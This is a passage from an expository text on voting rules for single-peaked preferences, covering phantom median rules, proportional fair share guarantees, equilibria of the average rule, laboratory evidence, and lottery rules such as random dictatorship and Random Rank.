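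Freeman and colleagues proved that, for a budget with two projects, the rule is the only one that is anonymous, continuous, strategy-proof and proportional. A rule is continuous if small changes in the ballots cause only small changes in the outcome. Aziz and colleagues then showed that anonymity is unnecessary and that unanimity can replace continuity. They also proved the equivalence with the stronger guarantees. Their article, which focuses on unanimous fair share, appeared in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* in August 2025.

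### Six voters

Aziz and colleagues illustrate the rules with six voters whose peaks are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.8 and 1. The median peak is 0 and the average is 0.3. The constrained median rule adds three phantoms at 1/6 and two at 5/6, and the median of the six peaks and five phantoms is 1/6. The uniform phantom rule instead places the five phantoms at 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6, which gives a median of 2/6.

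In this example, individual fair share requires every voter to be within 5/6 of the outcome. The median fails because the voter at 1 is a distance of 1 from its outcome. The constrained median just passes, with that voter exactly 5/6 away. Unanimous fair share also requires the four voters at 0 to be within 1/3 of the outcome. They are exactly 1/3 from the uniform phantom rule's outcome and only 1/6 from the constrained median's, so both rules meet this requirement.

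Proportional fairness also protects the pair at 0.8 and 1. They are 0.2 apart, so the outcome must be within 1−2/6+0.2, or about 0.87, of each. The constrained median also passes this test, since its outcome is only 0.83 from the voter at 1, but it fails once the fifth voter moves close enough to the sixth. The table gives the outcomes that each guarantee allows as the fifth peak moves from 0.8 to 1. The three rules return 0, 1/6 and 1/3 throughout.

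| Fifth voter's peak | Individual fair share | Unanimous fair share | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1/6 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 | 1/6 to 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 1/6 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 | 0.23 to 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/6 to 5/6 | only 1/3 | only 1/3 |

With the fifth peak at 0.9, the constrained median's outcome of 1/6 satisfies unanimous fair share but not proportional fairness, and with the fifth peak at 1 it fails both. The table also shows why someone might prefer proportional fairness. Unanimous fair share gives the pair no protection as a group when their peaks are 0.99 and 1, but doubles the minimum outcome when the peaks coincide. Under proportional fairness, once the two peaks are within 1/6 of each other, the minimum rises by 0.01 for every 0.01 that they move closer together.

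### The price in total welfare

The median minimises total distance, so any rule that departs from it to protect a minority makes voters worse off in total, at least if every unit of distance counts alike. To measure this loss, Aziz and colleagues set each voter's utility at 1 minus the distance to the outcome. They then divide the best possible total utility by the total under the rule, and take the largest value this ratio can reach for any set of peaks. A ratio of 1 means that the rule always achieves the best possible total.

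For individual fair share, suppose n−1 voters have their peak at 0 and one has a peak at 1. The best total is n−1, at an outcome of 0. Individual fair share requires at least 1/n, where the n−1 voters have a utility of 1−1/n each and the lone voter has 1/n. Dividing the first total by the second gives

1 + (n−2)/(n²−2n+2).

The constrained median has the lowest worst-case ratio of any rule that satisfies individual fair share. The ratio is 1.2 for three voters, 1.15 for six and 1.01 for a hundred. Protecting individuals leaves a large group almost no worse off, which is unsurprising because the protection is weak.

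Protecting groups can reduce total utility more than protecting individuals does. Suppose k voters have their peak at 1, and the other n−k, who are at least half, have theirs at 0. The highest possible total is n−k, but unanimous fair share requires an outcome of k/n, which gives a total of ((n−k)²+k²)/n. The ratio of the first total to the second is n(n−k)/(k²+(n−k)²). It is highest when the minority makes up about 29% of the voters, and for large groups the highest value approaches (√2+1)/2, or about 1.207. With 29 voters at 1 and 71 at 0, the total utility is 71 at the median and 58.8 under the uniform phantom rule, because moving from the median lowers the utility of each of the 71 by 0.29 and raises that of each of the 29 by the same amount.

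The uniform phantom rule achieves the lowest worst-case ratio of any rule that satisfies unanimous fair share, including rules that voters can manipulate. The worst-case loss therefore comes from the fair share guarantee, and requiring strategy-proofness as well does not increase it. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (2026) studies the same question for budgets with three or more projects and identifies the proportional rule with the highest welfare in a family that extends the phantom rules.

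These figures depend on how one measures the loss. If a voter at the far end of the scale still had some utility, every ratio would be lower. If one compares total distances rather than total utilities, the ratio is n−1 for every strategy-proof, anonymous and unanimous rule that satisfies individual fair share. Suppose 99 voters want 0 and one wants 0.01. All these rules return 0.01, because every phantom lies at 0.01 or higher. The total distance is then 0.99 instead of 0.01, 99 times as much, though nobody is more than 0.01 from their peak. The distance ratio is of little use for choosing between the constrained median and the uniform phantom rule, because it is the same for both and can be large even when every voter is close to their peak.

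### Guarantees scaled to the voters' spread

All four guarantees are defined relative to the whole scale, even when the voters disagree about only a small part of it. Suppose three residents want to spend 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 of the fund on the park. The uniform phantom rule has its phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3, above all the peaks, so it returns the highest peak, 0.3. One resident gets what they want, although the other two both want 0.1. This outcome satisfies proportional fairness because it is 0.2 from the two residents' shared peak, and proportional fairness allows a distance of up to 1/3. If the three had wanted 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the rule would have returned 0.7.

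A natural remedy is to replace the length of the scale with R, the distance between the lowest and highest peaks, as Aziz and colleagues do in defining strong proportional fairness. If the peaks of s of the n voters span a distance r, the outcome must be within R(1−s/n)+r of each of those peaks. In the example R is 0.2, so the outcome must be within 1/15 of the two residents at 0.1 and within 2/15 of the one at 0.3. Only 1/6, the average of the peaks, satisfies both.

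No strategy-proof rule satisfies this condition. Since R is at most 1, strong proportional fairness implies proportional fairness, which leaves only the uniform phantom rule, and the example shows that this rule violates the stronger condition. A direct proof needs only two voters. If their peaks are 0 and 0.5, each must be within 0.25 of the outcome, so the outcome is 0.25. If the voter at 0.5 reports 1 instead, R doubles and the outcome must be 0.5, which is this voter's peak. This manipulation works because a voter at the edge of the range can widen it by exaggerating. The original guarantees use a fixed scale, which voters cannot change.

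A much weaker condition causes the same problem. Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Random Rank*, consider only cases with two groups of voters, where everyone in a group has the same peak. They require the total distance to the outcome to be the same for both groups, which again puts the outcome at the average of the voters' peaks. No deterministic strategy-proof rule satisfies this condition, but a random rule can satisfy it in expectation.

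### Is distance the right measure?

The guarantees treat a distance of 0.5 as the same loss for everyone, but people may differ in how much they mind it. A resident with a peak at 0.9 may find anything below a proper park equally useless, while one with a peak at 0.1 may hardly care about a little extra spending.

Aziz and colleagues reply that a strategy-proof rule cannot take such differences into account, because it can use only the voters' peaks. If it also used reports of how strongly people feel, voters would have a reason to exaggerate. The group must therefore judge fairness behind what they call a "veil of ignorance" about everything except peaks. They argue that it should use one measure of closeness for all voters, and that the measure should treat both directions alike. In an earlier version of their article, they justify treating both directions alike on the grounds that every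 preference skewed in one direction has a mirror image skewed in the other.

These requirements would also allow other measures, such as the square of the distance. To choose among them, the authors consider two voters with peaks at 0 and 1, for whom the fair outcome is presumably 1/2. With plain distance, individual fair share requires exactly this outcome. With squared distance, each voter's loss may be at most 1/2, which allows any outcome from 0.29 to 0.71, including some that clearly favour one voter. With the square root of the distance, one voter would need an outcome of at most 1/4 and the other at least 3/4, so no outcome would satisfy both.

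This is a good defence of distance for a group that knows only the peaks, but a weaker one for a group that knows more, such as housemates who all mind cold more than heat. It also takes the ballots' units as given, although changing them can change the outcome. Suppose the park is a square whose cost is proportional to its area. Ballots could state its cost as a share of the fund, or its side length as a share of the longest side the town can afford. On the second kind of ballot, the three residents who want to spend 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 of the fund would write 0.32, 0.45 and 0.95. The uniform phantom rule returns a third of the fund on the first kind of ballot, but on the second it returns a side of 0.45, which costs 0.2 of the fund.

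The median gives 0.2 on both kinds of ballot. Jennings and colleagues prove that, apart from rules that ignore the ballots, the only anonymous strategy-proof rules with this stability are those that choose the kth-highest peak for some fixed k. All their phantoms lie at 0 or 1, where individual fair share does not allow any. A group must therefore choose between a rule that does not depend on the units and a rule that guarantees every voter a share. The choice is easier when the ballots concern money, because dollars are a natural unit for comparing contributions.

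### Who sets the ends of the scale?

The outcome depends on the endpoints of the allowed range as well as on the units. For the two housemates who want 18 and 21 degrees, individual fair share requires the phantom to be at the midpoint of the range. If the thermostat runs from 16 to 24 degrees, the phantom is at 20 and so is the outcome. If it runs from 5 to 25, the phantom is at 15 and the outcome is 18, the first housemate's ideal. If it runs from 15 to 35, the phantom is at 25 and the outcome is 21, the second housemate's ideal.

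Aziz and colleagues answer that a fixed and known interval is a standard assumption and suits decisions such as how much of a budget to spend, where the limits are spending nothing and spending all of it. They also show that voters' peaks can lie outside the interval. The rule can treat a peak beyond either end as a vote for that end, and the results still hold if the guarantees also measure distance from that end. This covers voters who want more than is possible, but it still takes the interval as given.

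A budget has natural endpoints, but its size still affects the outcome. Suppose three residents want to spend $10,000, $10,000 and $30,000 on the park. If the fund holds $100,000, the phantoms are at about $33,000 and $67,000 and the town spends $30,000. If the fund holds only $45,000, the phantoms are at $15,000 and $30,000 and the town spends $15,000. If each resident contributed a third of the fund, one resident's share would cover a $30,000 park in the first case but only a $15,000 park in the second. Residents who really did contribute equally therefore have a reason to accept the difference. The housemates have paid nothing into the range of their thermostat, so this argument gives them no reason to accept its midpoint.

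## The average and other fair rules that voters can manipulate

The two housemates could avoid arguing about the thermostat's range by averaging their reported peaks. Reports of 18 and 21 degrees give 19.5 whatever the range. If everyone reports their peak honestly, the average is in one respect fairer than any strategy-proof rule. But people have reasons to exaggerate, so the average's fairness depends on what happens when they do.

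### Fairness under honest reports

Suppose s of n voters share a peak. Each of the other n−s voters can pull the average away from that peak by at most 1/n, because no two points on the scale are more than 1 apart. The average is therefore within 1−s/n of the shared peak, as unanimous fair share requires. If the peaks of the s voters instead span a distance r, the rest of the group can pull the average away from any one member's peak by at most r in total. The average is then within 1−s/n+r of each member's peak, as proportional fairness requires.

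The same argument shows that the average satisfies strong proportional fairness, the version scaled to the voters' spread. If all the voters' peaks lie within a distance R of one another, each voter outside a group can pull the average away from it by at most R/n. No strategy-proof rule satisfies this stronger property.

The Nash rule chooses the outcome with the largest product of utilities, where a voter's utility is 1 minus their distance from the outcome. It is named after John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. For the residents at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.27 at the median of 0.2 and 0.28 at the average of 0.4, and it reaches its maximum of 0.288 at about 0.316. Aziz and colleagues quote Moulin's view that the rule is a "sensible compromise" between maximising total utility and maximising the lowest utility.

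The Nash rule also satisfies unanimous fair share. A small change in a voter's utility changes the product by a larger percentage when that utility is low, so each voter pulls on the outcome with strength 1 divided by their utility. If s voters share a peak at a distance d below the outcome, each has utility 1−d, and together they pull downwards with strength s/(1−d). Anyone whose peak is at or above the outcome has a utility of at least d, so the remaining voters pull upwards with strength at most (n−s)/d. The product is largest only if the upward pull is at least as strong as the downward one, so s/(1−d) ≤ (n−s)/d, which simplifies to d ≤ 1−s/n. Aziz and colleagues show that the rule satisfies proportional fairness too, because raising a report never lowers the outcome.

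### Where exaggeration ends

Neither the average nor the Nash rule is strategy-proof. Under the Nash rule, the resident at 0.9 can raise the outcome from 0.316 to 0.382 by reporting 1. Under the average, all three residents can gain by misreporting, and each gain gives the others a reason to change their reports. The process stops at an equilibrium, a list of reports at which no voter could gain by changing only their own.

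Under the average rule, a voter who knows the other reports can calculate their own best report by multiplying their peak by n, subtracting the sum of the other reports, and taking the nearest point on the scale. If the other two residents report honestly, this gives −0.8 for the resident at 0.1, −0.4 for the one at 0.2 and 2.4 for the one at 0.9. The first two therefore report 0 and the third reports 1, which makes the average 1/3. None of them can now do better, because the first two want a lower outcome and the third wants a higher one, but all three are already at the end of the scale.

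The uniform phantom rule also returns this result, 1/3, for the residents' true peaks. The two rules' results also match when one voter does not need to report an extreme. If the middle resident's peak were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the outer two would report 0 and 1 and the middle one would report 0.2, making the average 0.4, which is also what the uniform phantom rule returns for the true peaks.

### The equilibrium theorem

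Aziz and colleagues prove this for many rules at once. Suppose a rule is continuous, satisfies unanimous fair share and is strictly increasing, meaning that the outcome rises whenever any voter raises their report. Then an equilibrium exists, and in every equilibrium the outcome is the one that the uniform phantom rule gives for the true peaks. (This concerns pure equilibria, in which voters do not choose their reports at random.)

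An equilibrium exists by a standard fixed-point theorem. To show that its outcome is unique, let u be the uniform phantom outcome for the true peaks, and suppose that the equilibrium outcome y is below u. Let k be the number of voters with peaks at u or above. By the definition of the uniform phantom rule that Jennings and colleagues use, k/n is at least u. All k of these voters want an outcome above y. If they all reported 1, unanimous fair share would put the outcome at k/n or higher, above y, so at least one of them reports less than 1. This voter could raise their report slightly and move the outcome slightly towards their peak, so y is not an equilibrium outcome. The same argument with the scale reversed rules out any y above u.

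The proof uses fair share only for voters who report one end of the scale, so proportionality would be enough. For example, the average of the squared reports works poorly when voters are honest, because three residents who all want 0.5 get 0.25. In equilibrium, each reports about 0.71 and they get 0.5.

The equilibrium outcome is therefore still fair, since the uniform phantom rule gives every group its fair share as measured by true peaks. Elkind and colleagues describe this rule as an approximation to the average, but the two can differ substantially. If half of a town wants 0 and the other half wants 0.5, the average of the true peaks is 0.25 and the equilibrium outcome is 0.5. When the equilibrium outcome is y, at least a fraction y of the voters have peaks at y or above, so the average of the true peaks is at least y². By symmetry it is at most 2y−y². Both limits are within 1/4 of y,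 so the gap is never larger than in this example.

When voters manipulate the average, the outcome also depends, once again, on the ends of the scale. If the thermostat runs from 5 to 25 degrees, the housemate who wants 21 reports 25, the one who wants 18 reports 11, and the average is 18. If it runs from 16 to 24, they report 24 and 16, and the average is 20. The uniform phantom rule would have chosen the same temperature in each case.

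### Unequal weights and other averages

The result for averages goes back to Renault and Trannoy's *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (2003, published in a journal in 2005), which allows voters to have different weights. In equilibrium, the outcome is the median of the peaks and n−1 phantoms. The phantoms are the running totals of the weights, added from the voter with the highest peak to the one with the second-lowest. If the resident at 0.9 has half the total weight, the one at 0.2 has 30% and the one at 0.1 has 20%, the phantoms are at 0.5 and 0.8 and the outcome is 0.5. With equal weights, this is the uniform phantom rule.

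Renault and Trannoy point out that some tax systems already work this way. French companies must pay a training tax but may choose which institution receives it, and households in Ontario and Saskatchewan may direct their property taxes to the public or the separate school board. The share of the money going to each use is an average of the taxpayers' choices, weighted by how much tax each pays. When each side cares only about its own schools, the minority's schools get what the minority could have paid for by itself, so a prosperous minority is better protected than a poor one.

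Even with equal weights, a minority can do worse under the average rule than under majority voting. Suppose four voters want 0.4, four want 0.7 and two want 0.9. The median is 0.7. In the equilibrium of the average rule, the six voters who want 0.7 or 0.9 report 1 and the other four report 0, so the outcome is 0.6, further from the 0.9 that two voters want. The average rule helps minorities on the opposite side of the middle of the scale from the majority, but it can harm minorities on the same side that want a more extreme outcome.

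Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013), in *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules*, extended the result to a wide class of rules. Nunez and Xefteris, in *Implementation via approval mechanisms*, describe these rules as applying an increasing function to the average of the reports. The function determines the phantoms. If it squares the average of three reports, then one report of 1 and two of 0 give 1/9, while two reports of 1 and one of 0 give 4/9. The phantoms are therefore at 1/9 and 4/9, and our three residents end up with 0.2. A group could thus obtain many of Moulin's rules by averaging, but Yamamura concludes that it cannot obtain the average of the true peaks this way.

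### Where the theorem does not apply

The Nash rule is continuous and satisfies unanimous fair share, but it is not strictly increasing. Aziz and colleagues give the example of reports of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, for which the outcome is 0.5 and stays there if the last voter reports 1 instead. This allows bad equilibria. If three residents all report 0.5, the Nash rule returns 0.5, and no resident can change that alone, even by reporting 0 or 1. These reports are therefore an equilibrium even if all three want 0.1. With 100 voters, any common report from 1/99 to 98/99 is also an equilibrium, whatever the voters want. For the residents at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, reports of 0, 0 and 1 are an equilibrium with the fair outcome of 1/3, but the rule does not ensure that they will reach it.

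The theorem also assumes that voters reach an equilibrium. Renault and Trannoy assume that voters know one another's peaks and weights. In a large group, a voter usually only needs to know whether the outcome will be above or below their own peak. A resident who wants 0.9 can be fairly sure of this, but one who wants 0.35 may not know. Repeated votes would help, since Yamamura and Kawasaki prove that, under the rules they study, reports converge to an equilibrium if voters keep switching to their best responses.

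A harder problem arises when some voters exaggerate and others don't. Suppose 60 of 100 voters want 0.1 and the other 40 want 0.5. The table shows the average when each group reports either its true peak or the end of the scale that moves the average toward that peak.

| Who exaggerates | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.26 |
| Only the 60 who want 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Only the 40 who want 0.5 | 0.46 |
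| Everybody | 0.40 |

Honest voters keep their fair share whatever the others report, because the guarantee applies to any set of reports that includes theirs. In this case, however, it ensures the 40 only an outcome within 0.6 of their peak, which is true of every outcome. The 40 get 0.20 by reporting honestly, half of the 0.40 they would get by exaggerating as well. The uniform phantom rule gives them 0.40 if they report honestly.

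### Exaggeration in the laboratory

Nobody can observe voters' true peaks in a real vote, so the clearest evidence of manipulation comes from experiments that assign them. *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018) used the average as a simple model of policy in a parliament with proportional representation. The experiment put 168 students into groups of 21 and gave each student a position from 0 to 20. In each of 25 rounds, everyone chose a number, and students earned more the closer the average of their group's numbers was to their own position.

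The researchers left out positions 0, 10 and 20, where an honest report looks the same as a strategic one. In groups that knew that each position occurred exactly once, 44.4% of the remaining choices were at the extreme on the student's own side and only 8.9% were exactly honest. In groups that knew only that positions were random, the figures were 44.0% and 8.2%, so voters hardly needed to know one another's peaks to exaggerate.

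The students needed practice. In the first five rounds, without feedback, only about a quarter of choices were at the predicted extreme. Once students in the less informed groups saw the results and kept the same position, the share rose from 30% in the first two rounds to 51% in the last two. Students near the ends of the scale chose the extreme more than twice as often as those near the centre (58% against 23% in the better informed groups). Men chose it more often than women, and students who had taken a game theory course chose it more often than those who had not. This supports the worry that manipulable rules favour some voters over others for reasons unrelated to what they want.

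The group outcomes settled close to 10, as the theory predicts. But positions were spread evenly from 0 to 20, so honest reports would also have averaged 10, and the result is only weak evidence for the theorem. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) provides a better test. It compares the average with the median and with the Olympic mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports before averaging. In theory, trimming does not discourage exaggeration unless only the median report is left, but it does move the outcome towards the median voter's peak. For five voters, the phantoms are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 under the average, but at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 under the Olympic mean, which therefore does not give a lone voter their fair share. In the laboratory, groups of five behaved much as predicted. Participants with extreme peaks exaggerated somewhat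 less as trimming increased, but not by enough to stop the outcome from moving towards the median peak.

### Averaging or a strategy-proof rule?

In theory, averaging strategic reports gives the same outcome as applying the uniform phantom rule to honest ones. The average's one theoretical advantage is that every voter can always move the outcome. Under the uniform phantom rule, if three residents all report 0.6, none can change the outcome alone, so this is an equilibrium even when all three want 0.2. Louis and colleagues show that the median has such equilibria at every point of the scale. They regard these equilibria as largely a theoretical artefact, since everyone would have to settle on the same wrong number, and exclude them by considering only equilibria that no group of voters could gain by leaving together.

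A strategy-proof rule does not guarantee honest ballots either. When De Sinopoli and colleagues ran their experiment using the median with 84 new students, only 19.6% of choices were exactly honest, and the share did not grow with practice. Much of the misreporting had no effect, because a voter above the median who reports an even higher number does not change the outcome. But outcomes varied more from round to round than under the average, so some of the misreporting did matter.

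Other evidence favours the median. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had groups of five divide a budget among three projects, using either the average or the project-by-project median scaled to fit the budget. They chose the peaks so that the most natural equilibria of the two rules gave the same division. Participants achieved higher total welfare under the scaled median and, when they knew one another's peaks, reached efficient outcomes more often. With three projects it is harder to work out how best to exaggerate, and mistakes under the average are harmful. The scaled median is not strategy-proof, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the uniform phantom rule.

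Averaging also doesn't guarantee more total utility. Aziz and colleagues find that even with honest reports, its worst-case welfare ratio is the same as the uniform phantom rule's. The advantage of honest averaging is that its fairness does not depend on the ends of the scale, but a group gets this only if nearly everyone reports honestly. Two housemates choosing a temperature might manage it, because each would notice if the other claimed to like 11 degrees. In a town of strangers, the uniform phantom rule is the safer choice, because residents lose nothing by reporting what they want.

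## Choosing by lottery

Suppose the housemates' thermostat had only two settings, 18 and 21 degrees, and one housemate wanted 18 and the other 21. Any definite choice would give one of them everything and the other nothing, but a coin toss would at least give them equal chances. Aziz et al., in *Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Fairness in Resource Allocation*, describe the same problem for two people who both want a single good. Whoever misses out will envy the other, but a draw treats them alike beforehand. Pycia and Ünver (2014), in *Decomposing Random Mechanisms*, mention the use of lotteries for school places, juries and military drafts, and in the election of the doges of Venice, which used one method for more than 500 years.

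When the options lie on a line, as thermostat settings do, a compromise is usually available, so there is less need for a lottery. But lotteries can still be useful. The average of voters' true peaks is fair wherever the scale begins and ends, but voters can manipulate a rule that picks the average of the peaks they report. A random rule can produce the true average in expectation without giving anyone a reason to lie.

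### What counts as gaining from a lottery

A ranking of outcomes doesn't settle how a voter compares lotteries. Two people who both rank 19 degrees first, 20 second and 21 third may disagree about whether 20 for certain is better than an even chance of 19 or 21. Allan Gibbard proposed the now-standard, cautious definition of strategy-proofness for random rules in 1977. A random rule is strategy-proof if, for every number k, an honest report is at least as likely as any other report to give the voter one of their k best options. Economists say that the lottery from an honest report stochastically dominates the others. This is the same as requiring that honesty maximise the voter's expected utility under every utility function that fits their ranking, as Chatterji, Sen and Zeng point out in *A characterization of single-peaked preferences via random social choice functions* (2016).

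A weaker definition requires only that no voter can reduce their expected distance from the outcome by misreporting. The 2022 article by Aziz and colleagues contains a rule that meets this definition but not Gibbard's. It returns the average of the reported peaks with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks one of them at random. If the resident at 0.9 reports 1 instead, the average rises from 0.4 to 0.433, but the resident may also end up with a park of 1 instead of 0.9. These effects cancel, so the resident's expected distance is 0.5 either way.

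Now suppose this resident thinks any park smaller than 0.42 is useless and is nearly indifferent among larger ones. Reporting honestly gives a useful park with probability 1/6, while reporting 1 gives one with probability 2/3, so the resident does better by lying. Rules that are strategy-proof only in expected distance, including the left-right-middle lottery used to protect the worst-off voter, therefore rely on a strong assumption about how people feel about risk.

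### Lotteries in place of phantoms

Ehlers, Peters and Storcken (2002), in *Strategy-proof probabilistic decision schemes for one-dimensional single-peaked preferences*, described all the unanimous random rules on the real line that are strategy-proof in Gibbard's sense. Peters, Roy and Sadhukhan (2021), in *Unanimous and strategy-proof probabilistic rules for single-peaked preference profiles on graphs*, note that this description also holds for a finite list of ordered options.

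A fixed-ballot rule assigns each set of voters a fixed lottery over the options, called its ballot. The rule returns this lottery when the members of the set report the highest option and everyone else reports the lowest. The ballot of the empty set always selects the lowest option, and the ballot of all the voters always selects the highest. Adding voters to a set must never reduce the probability that its ballot selects a given option or a higher one.

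Chatterji, Roy and colleagues (2021) give an example with two voters and four options in *Probabilistic Fixed Ballot Rules and Hybrid Domains*. Here are their numbers, with the housemates as the voters and four thermostat settings as the options.

| Voters in the set | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First housemate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second housemate | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
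| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability that the outcome is at least t degrees is the probability of t or higher on the ballot for the set of voters whose peaks are at t or higher. Suppose the first housemate wants 19 and the second wants 21. Only the second has a peak of 20 or more, so the outcome is 21 with probability 0.1, and 20 or more with probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Both have peaks of 19 or more, so the outcome is certain to be at least 19. The rule therefore returns 19 with probability 0.7, 20 with probability 0.2 and 21 with probability 0.1.

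If the second housemate reports 20 instead of 21, the probability of 0.1 on 21 moves to 20 and nothing else changes. The rules are strategy-proof because lying cannot raise the total probability of a voter's k best options, for any k. These options form an unbroken stretch around the voter's peak x. Say that the outcome reaches an option if it is at or above it. Lowering the report from x to y can only reduce the probabilities of reaching the options above y and up to x, and it leaves the other probabilities of reaching an option unchanged. The outcome is therefore no more likely to reach the bottom of the stretch and exactly as likely to go beyond its top, so the stretch cannot gain probability. Raising a report has the mirror-image effect.

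### Drawing a rule before the vote

The housemates can also run their rule by drawing a phantom from the second housemate's ballot, since the second housemate has the higher peak, and taking the median of the phantom and the two peaks. The phantom is at 18 or 19 with probability 0.7, and the median is then 19. Otherwise the median is the phantom itself, which is at 20 with probability 0.2 and at 21 with probability 0.1.

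Peters, Roy and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic strategy-proof rules over single-peaked domains*, and Pycia and Ünver independently proved that every unanimous and strategy-proof random rule for single-peaked preferences over finitely many options is a lottery over min-max rules. These are Moulin's deterministic rules, which can give voters unequal power. If the random rule is also anonymous, it is a lottery over phantom rules.

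Pycia and Ünver prove this by splitting the ballots into min-max rules. From each ballot they take the highest option with positive probability, and these options define one rule. Its weight is the smallest probability that the ballots give to these options. They subtract this weight from each of those probabilities and repeat until no probability is left. For the housemates, this takes six steps. The housemates use the rule that picks the lower peak with probability 0.4, the rule that picks the higher peak with probability 0.1, and a rule with a phantom at 19 or 20 with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.2 goes to two rules that treat the housemates differently, which is possible because their ballots differ.

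A group can therefore draw the rule first, announce it and then collect the votes. Voters need to understand only one deterministic rule, and voting honestly remains their best strategy even when they know the result of the draw. Computer scientists call a random rule universally truthful if it is a lottery over strategy-proof deterministic rules.

Not every strategy-proof lottery rule is a mixture of strategy-proof deterministic rules. Pycia and Ünver consider one person, who may rank three options in any order, and a rule that returns the person's first and second choices with probability 1/2 each. This rule is strategy-proof in Gibbard's sense. A strategy-proof deterministic rule for one person gives them their favourite item from a fixed menu, so a mixture of such rules amounts to a random menu. To return the second choice half the time, the menu would have to lack the first choice half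 the time, whichever option that is. Each of the three options would then be missing with probability 1/2, so the menu would lack 1.5 options on average. But no menu can lack more than one option, because the only one left might be the person's third choice, which the rule never returns. Peters and colleagues show that even unanimous rules can fail to be such mixtures when the options lie on a branching network instead of a line.

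### Drawing a voter

The simplest random rule picks a voter at random and returns that voter's peak. Economists call this random dictatorship, and voters may have unequal chances of being picked. If the three residents have equal chances, the outcome is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9 with probability 1/3 each, and the mean outcome is 0.4, the average of their peaks.

Random dictatorship is a fixed-ballot rule. The ballot for a set of s voters out of n gives the highest option, 1, with probability s/n and the lowest, 0, otherwise. The uniform phantom rule always gives s/n for the same set. When every voter wants 0 or 1, the two rules have the same expected outcome, but random dictatorship spreads the outcome as widely as possible and the uniform phantom rule doesn't spread it at all.

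The main strength of random dictatorship is that it is strategy-proof even when preferences aren't single-peaked. The resident with a peak at 0.9 who prefers 0.1 to 0.2 can manipulate the median, but can't gain by misreporting here, since a ballot matters only if the draw picks it. Gibbard proved in 1977 that when voters may rank three or more options in any order, random dictatorships are the only unanimous and strategy-proof random rules. Chatterji, Roy and colleagues study an intermediate case, where preferences are single-peaked towards the ends of the line but arbitrary in the middle. If all the peaks lie in the middle, a unanimous and strategy-proof random rule must again be a random dictatorship.

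The thermostat example shows how other rules can give people a reason to lie. Suppose the second housemate likes 21 best, then 19, then 20. An honest report gives 21 or 19 with probability 0.8, while a report of 19 gives 19 for certain. If the housemate dislikes 20 enough, they do better by reporting 19.

The main objection to random dictatorship is that it never produces a compromise. Chatterji, Sen and Zeng imagine two voters and a thousand options, where each voter's favourite is the other's last choice and both rank the same other option second. Random dictatorship gives that option no chance. They therefore require that when two roughly equal groups have different favourites but the same second choice, that choice has some probability of being selected. If the possible preferences are connected enough, a unanimous and strategy-proof random rule that uses only peaks can meet this requirement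 only when preferences are single-peaked, on a line or a branching network. Such a rule exists whenever preferences are single-peaked. On a line, then, a group that uses random dictatorship gives up compromises that it could have had without giving voters a reason to lie.

### Random Rank

Aziz and colleagues derive nearly the same lottery from strong proportionality, their condition for two groups of voters. If every peak is at α or β, and s of the n voters share a peak, the outcome must be within (1−s/n)(β−α) of that peak. Only the average of the peaks satisfies this. With two residents at 0 and one at 1/3, the outcome must be 1/9. The uniform phantom rule returns 1/3, the lone resident's peak.

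No deterministic strategy-proof rule satisfies strong proportionality, because a voter could gain by exaggerating their peak to widen the gap between the two points. A random rule can satisfy it in expectation, meaning that the expected distance from each voter to the outcome stays within the limit. Random Rank draws a number k from 1 to n, each equally likely, and returns the kth lowest peak. If two residents have peaks at 0 and one has a peak at 1/3, the rule returns 0 with probability 2/3 and 1/3 otherwise, so the mean outcome is 1/9.

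By the theorem, when voters care only about their distance from the outcome, Random Rank is the only random rule that is universally anonymous, universally truthful and strongly proportional in expectation. A universally anonymous rule is a lottery over anonymous deterministic rules.

The proof limits where the phantoms can be. Strong proportionality also applies when all voters agree, so every deterministic rule in the lottery must be unanimous and therefore a phantom rule. These rules differ only in the positions of their n−1 phantoms. Suppose i voters are at β and the rest are at a lower point α. The outcome is β if the ith-lowest phantom is at β or above, and α if that phantom is at α or below. By the fairness condition, the first case has probability at most i/n and the second at most 1−i/n, wherever α and β are.

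When β is 1, the phantom is at or below any α less than 1 with probability at most 1−i/n. It is therefore at 1 with probability at least i/n, and the cap makes this probability exactly i/n. By the same argument at the other end, the phantom is at 0 with probability 1−i/n. These two probabilities sum to 1, so every phantom is at 0 or 1. Each possible number of phantoms at 1, from 0 to n−1, has probability 1/n. A phantom rule whose phantoms are all at the ends returns the peak of a fixed rank, so the lottery is Random Rank.

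Jennings and colleagues found that the rules that pick a fixed rank are also the ones that don't depend on the ballots' units. Random Rank doesn't depend on them either, so the lottery over outcomes is the same whether residents state the park's area or its side length. The theorem also holds when the line has no ends. The housemates get 18 or 21 with equal probability whatever range their thermostat covers.

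For any reports, Random Rank and random dictatorship with equal chances produce the same lottery, but they differ in what the group learns from the draw. Under random dictatorship, the group may learn that the resident at 0.9 will decide alone, while under Random Rank it may learn that the lowest peak will win, whoever reports it. Only Random Rank is still anonymous after the draw, which is why the theorem singles it out. This matters if the group draws before voting, since people may resent a named dictator more than a rule that favours low spending. If the draw comes after the vote, the two procedures are hard to tell apart.

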